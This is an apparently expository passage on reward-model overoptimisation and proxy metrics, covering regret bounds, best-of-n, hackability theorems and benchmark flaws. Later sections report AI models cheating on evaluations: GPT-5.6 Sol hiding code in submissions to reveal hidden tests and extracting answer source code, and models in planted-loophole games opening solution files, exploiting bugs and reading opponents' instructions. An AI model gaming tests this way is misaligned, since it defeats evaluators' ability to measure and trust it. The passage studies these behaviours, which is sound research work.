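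The reward model in the medicine example has a correlation of 0.989 with the true reward. Always giving the correct response raises the proxy by 0.33 standard deviations with $\chi^2 = 0.11$, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29. Always giving the dangerous response raises the proxy by the same amount, but with $\chi^2 = 1{,}999$. The theorem then allows the true reward to fall by up to 6.35 standard deviations, and it falls by 6.28.

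A weak correlation guarantees very little. A policy can raise the proxy by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and improvement on the goal is guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 60% when the correlation $r$ is 0.8 and 95% when it is 0.3.

Based on the theorem, one could train on the proxy minus a penalty of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the theorem's right-hand side is positive for some policy, that policy's true reward is higher than the base policy's. But there may be no such policy, so training this way does not guarantee an improvement.

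Using the bound requires knowing $r$, but an estimate of $r$ can easily miss rare errors. Of samples of a thousand responses, 61% contain no dangerous response. In those samples the measured correlation is exactly 1, so the theorem would appear to require no penalty. Most engineers who estimated $r$ from a thousand responses would therefore train the policy that always gives the dangerous response.

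KL and chi-squared penalties treat unlikely responses very differently. A policy that always gives the dangerous response has a KL divergence of only 7.6 nats from the reference policy, because KL depends on the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become. Its chi-squared divergence is 1,999, because chi-squared uses the ratio itself.

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's in each state, but small differences can add up when an agent takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy trained on a proxy that included the cost of insulin gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on choices alone can almost never guarantee an improvement, so they compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes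 each action. The two comparisons are the same for a chat model that gives a single response.

In the diabetes simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72,600. Training on the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. The true reward was −73,400 with a KL penalty on choices and −47,600 with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chat model, with a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, the scores were 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers could not identify without the true reward.

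### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect of coverage clearly because its only setting is the number of samples. In the medicine example, it returns the dangerous response whenever that response is among the samples.

| Samples | Chance of the dangerous response | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.39 |
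| 10,000 | 99.3% | 0.99 |

Going from one sample to three helps because a correct response is then almost always available. After that, more samples mostly add chances to draw the response that the reward model overrates. Quality rises and then falls in the same way in experiments on overoptimisation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with this shape. Let $\pi^*$ be a good policy to compare with, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n against $\pi^*$ is at most

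$$\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that $n$ is larger than roughly $C(\pi^*)$. The first term is the risk that no sample is as good as a response from $\pi^*$. The second comes from errors in the scores: best-of-n can make any response at most $n$ times likelier than the reference policy does, so its coverage coefficient is at most $n$.

With the best choice of $n$, this bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. They also prove that any method with access only to samples and scores has regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ for some true reward and reward model, where $C$ is an upper bound on the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. This lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so if the error $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 1,000,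 the lower bound does too, but the guarantee for best-of-n falls by a factor of only 100.

Best-of-n matches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if no single response is much more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the reference policy. This requirement is stronger than good average coverage.

To reach the limit in general, the researchers propose a pessimistic method that approximates the policy with the highest reward after a chi-squared penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to

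$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\{\hat r(y) - \lambda,\, 0\}$$

where the penalty's strength determines the cutoff $\lambda$. Because the weight grows in a straight line with the score, a rare response can't take over as easily as it can when the weight is exponential. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the method would give the dangerous response in the medicine example about 0.06% of the time. Drawing more samples leaves this figure almost unchanged, because the number of samples no longer controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

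The best penalty strength depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$ and the reward model's error, and engineers may not know either one. On school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method levelled off.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-n that grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. In the paper's experiments, a softened version of best-of-n, which favours high scores without always choosing the highest, degraded less than the standard version when the reward model was poor.

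Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question both the error measure and the target. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not which response best-of-n picks, so they instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two responses differently. Their target is the *win rate*, which is how often a policy's response beats one from the reference policy, with a tie counted as half a win. For this target, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithm, while the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the best available.

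Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking when $n$ is large, so Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top $1/M$ of the samples. This is a form of quantilisation, and no response becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was before. With $M = 10$, the dangerous response would appear about 0.5% of the time, no matter how many samples the system draws.

Their results don't conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two papers have different targets. A win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing response is. In the medicine example, a policy that is always vague has a win rate of 5%, and one that is always dangerous has a win rate of 0.03%. These differ by only about five percentage points, although the policies' true rewards differ by half the full range. The win rate suits comparisons of everyday quality, but it is a poor target if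 a few responses could do serious harm.

### Choosing which responses to label

Engineers can also improve coverage by changing the data. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a team that can afford expert labels for a limited number of responses and uses them to correct a cheap reward before training on it. With a KL penalty of price $\beta$, they bound the regret by

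$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \cdot C_{\max} \cdot \operatorname{Var}_\rho(r^* - \hat r)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution from which the team draws responses to label and $\hat r$ is the corrected reward. The regret here includes the KL penalty. $C_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which any response is likelier under the trained policies than under $\rho$. It covers the policy trained on the corrected reward, the one trained on the true reward, and those trained on mixtures of the two.

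Labelling the current model's own responses can leave $C_{\max}$ very large. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this in a setting much like the medicine example, with one good output and $K$ equally likely bad ones that the proxy reward overrates. Each label corrects the reward only for the output that received it. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs with a total probability of 0.0005. According to their theorem, even after about 143,000 labels on the model's own outputs, there is a 95% chance that enough errors remain for the trained policy to produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time. With stronger optimisation, this share approaches 100%.

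Their remedy, *envelope sampling*, weights each output by the highest probability it could have under any policy trained on a plausible reward, meaning one close to the proxy reward. In the same example, about 1,540 labels drawn this way are enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. The researchers acknowledge that usually nobody can verify that the true reward is this close to the proxy. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, however, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on the original model's responses did not.

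More labels cannot make up for responses missing from the data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers rewards built from features of states and actions. If the data leaves out a direction in feature space that the best policy uses, no method of choosing what to label can recover it.

### Why no useful proxy is safe for every policy

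Each of these bounds depends on how far a policy moves from the data. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe without limiting how far the policy moves. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

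They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, this happens only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Adding a potential-based bonus falls under the first case because it doesn't change how policies are ranked.

A proxy that ranks every response correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose a new proxy for the medicine example scores the correct, vague and dangerous responses at 1, 0.6 and 0, when their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that is always vague has an average true reward of 0.5, while one that is correct 55% of the time and dangerous 45% of the time averages 0.55. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.55, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

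The proof uses mixtures like this one. If two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, every other policy's value lies some fraction of the way from the worst to the best. If a policy's fraction differs between the two rewards, as 0.5 and 0.6 do here, a mixture of the best and worst policies with a fraction in between ranks above that policy under one reward and below it under the other. This reversal is ruled out only if the fractions agree for every policy, which makes the two orders identical. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

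With a finite set of policies, useful exceptions always exist. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean without randomizing, the proxy and the true reward never put two choices in opposite orders. But if it can also choose at random, cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time (1 versus 0.9), even though its true reward is lower (1 versus 1.9).

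The theorem rules out a proxy that never misorders any pair of policies, even by a tiny amount. The earlier bounds are compatible with it because they guarantee less. Laidlaw and colleagues compare each policy only with the base policy, and guarantee an improvement only when the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty for distance. Two policies that both meet this condition may still be in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues allow a loss but limit its size. In the example with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, choosing the policy with the higher proxy reward can never lose more than 0.1 of true reward, because the proxy is never wrong by more than that.

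Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only misordered policies are ones that training would never reach, and they note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes beyond the theorem, which rules out safety only for unrestricted optimisation. A policy that stays close to well-covered data can still have a guarantee.

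## Measuring the gap when the target can only be sampled

The coverage bounds on a trained policy depend on quantities that engineers rarely know, such as a reward model's error on unlabelled responses. Engineers can instead estimate the gap by experiment. They choose a stand-in target that can score any response, then optimise the proxy in small steps and record both scores after each one. The proxy score should rise throughout. The stand-in's score shows how much the responses actually improved and when further optimisation started to make them worse.

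### Optimising in known steps

Best-of-n sampling suits this kind of experiment because the amount of optimisation follows from $n$ alone. Rank all the responses that the reference policy might give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a particular response. For one random draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so best-of-n makes a response at position $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, which gives the formula stated earlier:

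$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 64$, the 3.2 nats given earlier come from $4.16 - 0.98$.

The stand-in's average score also takes little compute to estimate. OpenAI describes a method that draws one pool of more than $n$ responses and considers every subset of size $n$. Drawing $n$ new responses each time and scoring only the winner would waste most of the draws. With a pool of ten and $n = 3$, there are 120 subsets. The response with the highest proxy score wins 36 of them and the next wins 28, so the estimate weights their stand-in scores by 36/120 and 28/120, and continues this way down the ranking. The same pool also works for other values of $n$ below its size, so one batch of samples gives the whole curve of average score against $n$.

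### A larger reward model as the judge

For a chat model, human judgments would be the natural stand-in for the goal, but fitting a curve takes a very large number of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score, which they set to average zero for the initial policy.

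With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the researchers doubt that it holds for very small amounts of training.

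The researchers chose both formulas to describe the data and derived neither from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already seen.

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies gave higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger ones didn't need much less data to pass this threshold. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while a single pass over four times as much data did much better.

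The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes to compare, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore has a different effect on each method, and an engineer can't assume that a limit that is safe for one is safe for the other.

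At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with an explicit KL penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A penalty can still look very valuable when the penalised policy is compared with an unpenalised one trained well past its peak, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a chat model.

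Collecting new comparisons during training might delay the peak. Suppose engineers train in $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model to new comparisons before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score $\beta d \log k$ higher at total distance $d$ than with a single round. This is a calculation under simplifying assumptions.

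### What later experiments changed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews later work in which other researchers found the same rise and fall when training policies directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Combining several reward models can reduce the fall.

The 2022 experiment left unclear how the curve depends on the amount of data, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean pattern. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the $n$ that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

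For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit very slightly better than the one in $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two fits are close because $\log M$ only went from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is close to a straight line over that range. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ when the labels had no noise. The safe conclusion is that returns to data diminish very fast.

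Their theory gives a reason. It treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the limit on KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the reference policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data doesn't distinguish among the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The highest of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, so when data is the limit, doubling this maximum requires raising $2pM$ to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

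The formula suggests letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, since drifting further gains nothing. But the formula is only an upper bound. In the construction used to show that this bound can nearly be reached, the proxy is the exact expected gold score given the data, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold score. The theory therefore explains why the gold score levels off, but its fall must have another cause.

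### Why the error's distribution matters

In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the proxy score was the goal $V$ plus an independent normal error $X$ of equal variance, and a score of 4 predicted a goal value of 2. For any two variances, the expected goal value among responses with proxy score $s$ is

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

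The relationship is a straight line with no peak. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind alone therefore can't produce the fall they measured.

The answer is very different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The last column below uses one such distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance also equals the goal's.

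| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |

If the goal value and the error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, because very large values are so rare. If the error has a heavy tail, one enormous error is more likely than two large values together, so the highest scores mostly indicate large errors. The gain from selection then disappears, and the expected goal value falls back towards the average it had before selection. Selecting for scores above a threshold can't push it below that average as long as the error is independent of the goal value, because a response with a higher goal value needs less error to pass.

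Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty helps. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that draws 1% of its responses from those scoring above 1,000 raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that draws only one response in 100,000 from those scoring above a million raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

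If the goal itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average goal value, even as its proxy score rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy ends up no worse than it started. They add that many other kinds of policy also score well, and training may not find the ones that fail this way. Capping the reward rules them out.

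With light tails and an independent error, the penalty works well. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the price of drift. Because the goal and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how goal values are distributed. The policy therefore reaches the same average goal value as if it had been trained on the goal itself at the same price. It drifts further, because it also selects for error, but the extra drift does no harm. Reducing $\beta$ always raises the average goal value, without limit if the goal has none.

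To find out which case real reward models resemble, the researchers scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open models. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for unusually high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would drift by 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. No search can cover every sequence, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error.

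### When the error depends on the goal

If reward models have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors are harmless, the fall in the gold score needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because responses with large errors may have features that the gold model scores low. For example, a policy that learns to pad its answers might get increasingly inflated proxy rewards as its text gets worse.

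Even slight dependence between the error and the goal can stop the expected goal from growing without limit as selection gets stricter. In one of the researchers' examples, the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An independent error with variance 4 would let the expected goal grow without limit. In this example, though, almost all the highest scores come from responses with mediocre goal values, because only those have errors. The researchers state that the expected goal goes to 0 as selection gets stricter. It actually goes to 1, because a response with a goal value near the top of the interval needs slightly less error to reach a high score, but it still stops growing.

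Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption altogether. Suppose the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among responses with proxy scores above a high threshold $m$, the average goal value is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the slope is 0.8 if the error is independent of the goal, 0.71 if their covariance is 1, and 1 if their covariance is −1. Dependence changes the rate of gain, but the relationship stays linear. The slope is positive whenever the proxy and the goal are positively correlated, which the paper ensures by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Jointly normal errors, independent or not, therefore can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

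The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Selecting for high proxy scores then drives the average goal value to zero, its minimum. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, the average goal among responses scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of $1/x^4$, it is about 0.00000001. A lighter tail would have improved the outcome if the error were independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this example to show that the outcome can depend on how goal and error are linked as much as on the tail, and they do not claim that real reward models behave this way.

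A random sample from the reference policy contains few extreme errors, so it provides little information about the tail of the error distribution or the link between the proxy and the goal. This is why the proxy should be measured again after each increase in optimisation, instead of measuring a correlation once at the start.

### Tests that reject correct code

The same question arises when the proxy is software tests instead of a learned reward model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems widely used to compare AI models. For each problem, a model receives a report of a real bug in an open-source Python project and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The natural stand-in for the target is the judgment of engineers who read the report and decide whether a correct fix would pass the tests.

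Three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, by at least six engineers per problem, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. For 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other flaws.

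The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its o3 model tended to fail, and unfair tests cause failures. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. The 362 problems OpenAI didn't pick are unlikely to have tests that reject every correct fix, since o3 regularly passed them. They may have tests that accept wrong fixes, which a sample of failures would not reveal.

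Some models passed unfair tests. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter, recalled from the project's release notes, that the tests required but the description never mentioned. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. A higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

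It later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The company's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the count omits any flaws in those.

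This audit didn't start from failures alone, so it also found tests that were too lenient. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that an incomplete fix could pass, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests matter more than strict ones if developers train on them, because training will reward the incomplete fixes. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, even if it solves all the others.

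OpenAI has a commercial interest in how these benchmarks rate its models, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes an audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it counts only tasks that a model can't fairly pass, not lenient ones.

### How to count cheating

Deciding whether a model passed a fair test can be as hard as deciding whether the test is fair, which took engineers a lot of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people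 from a few minutes to about a day.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

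| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs of the same model. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

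METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions, but still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Planting the loophole

METR had to detect cheating after the fact. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts known loopholes into the environment so that a program can detect each use. The paper pairs each of 21 text games with a simulated file system that the model can access. In puzzles such as Wordle, a file contains the solution, and the program records a hack whenever the model opens it. Five games also have a planted bug, such as one in the Tower of Hanoi that allows a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the model can read the opponent's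 instructions or write text that the opponent will see.

Twelve models each played every game in runs of three. On average, 17.2% of runs contained at least one hack, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Loophole | Average hack rate |
|---|---|
| Using the planted bug | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Opening the solution file | 12.7% |
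| Writing to the opponent | 3.8% |

How often a model exploits one kind of loophole is a poor guide to how often it exploits another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but used a planted bug in 28% of runs. Each model's rate for the planted bugs comes from about 25 runs, five per game, so differences of ten or even twenty percentage points between models may be due to chance.

In separate experiments with five of the models, harder versions of the same puzzles usually led to more hacking. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference. In long runs of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

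The detection is exact, but it covers only events that the designers decided in advance to call hacks. The standard instructions for Wordle don't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. They argue that much of the behaviour was deliberate, citing repeated hacks and the models' written reasoning. A different designer could reasonably allow models to open files nobody had mentioned, and the hack rate for that loophole would then be zero.

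### Errors that the stand-in shares

Each of these experiments compares one measure with another. Let $p$ be a response's proxy score, $g$ its score on the stand-in, and $v$ its value by the designers' intention. If we suppose for the moment that $v$ is a number (whether any such fact exists is a separate question), then

$$p - v = (p - g) + (g - v)$$

The experiments estimate the first bracket. The second depends on whoever chose the stand-in: the researchers who used a 6-billion-parameter model as the judge, the engineers who decided what a bug report implied, or the METR staff who defined cheating.

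A larger experiment estimates $p - g$ more precisely but does not change $g - v$. When a proxy learns from the stand-in's labels, the two errors are unlikely to cancel, because the proxy also learns the stand-in's mistakes. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment learned from human comparisons. If its raters liked flattery, a policy that grew steadily more flattering during training would have scored higher on both curves.

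## What can be claimed when the target is only an intention

A theorem can only relate things that have formal definitions, so no theorem can bound the difference $g - v$ between the score a stand-in gives a response and the response's value as measured by the designers' intention. Computer scientists argued about the same limit in the 1980s, when they debated whether a program could be proved correct.

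### What a proof of correctness relates

To verify a program, a programmer writes a specification, a formal description of what the program should do, and proves that the program meets it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of a program that factors numbers. The specification requires that, given a number $C$, the program produce numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. The programmer proves that the program does this and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, because the specification allows 1 as a factor. If the programmer excludes 1, the next version might return −1 and −14, again with a valid proof.

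Smith concludes that such a proof establishes only the "relative consistency" of two formal objects, the program and the specification. He still thinks writing the proof is worthwhile, because it forces programmers to state their assumptions and often uncovers bugs.

A consistency theorem for a surrogate loss has the same form, with the target loss in place of the specification. It holds whether or not anyone wants a low target loss.

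Smith's main example is the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat discounted the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Verifying the software would probably not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model of the world left out the moon. But everyone agreed on what the system was for, and anyone could check soon afterwards whether missiles had been coming.

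People may also disagree about the purpose. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, a department that takes it to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes code to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If a correct program is one that does what was intended, he asks, "whose intent matters?" The same question applies to a chat model, where the intent could be that of its users, its raters, the company that sells it or whoever wrote the raters' instructions.

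The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which makes a physical machine do things. He was concerned with the gap between the algorithm and the machine, rather than Smith's gap between the specification and what people wanted. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a joint letter to the journal, ten computer scientists objected that Fetzer had wrongly assumed that verification aims to provide an absolute guarantee.

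*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a mailing-list post, offers a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is possible, but it also supports Smith, because the proof doesn't show whether the program is useful. The equivalent in machine learning is a target loss that is zero for every output, so every surrogate is consistent with it.

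Barwise replied in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that Fetzer's objection would count equally against all applied mathematics. We can apply theorems about a mathematical model to the physical world if the model fits, and experience can justify trusting the fit. This is a good answer for computer hardware, because engineers can test a chip against its model. The only way to test a specification against an intention is to show people some outputs and ask whether they wanted them. The user of the factoring program knew at once that 1 and 14 were wrong, but still had no specification that would exclude every other bad answer.

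In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later claimed that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, Smith's gap causes more accidents than Fetzer's.

### What disappears with the formula

Regret is defined for a spam filter but not for a chat model's helpfulness, because nobody can say how helpful the best possible chat model would be or what units to measure it in. If two designers describe that best model differently, no calculation will show that either is wrong.

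Critics also can't calculate counterexamples when the target is only an intention. The case of the three responses A, B and C refuted the claim that the logistic fit always minimises ranking error, because anyone can compute the errors and compare them. A critic of a chat model can point to a response that looks unhelpful, but if the designers reply that they wanted responses like it, no calculation can show who is right.

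Rates of convergence also can't be claimed when the target is only an intention. For smooth losses, the $\psi$-bound shows how much further surrogate regret must fall to cut the limit on target regret by a factor of ten. Statisticians can estimate the rate at which more comparisons bring a reward model closer to its raters' choices, but nobody can give the rate at which those comparisons bring it closer to helpfulness.

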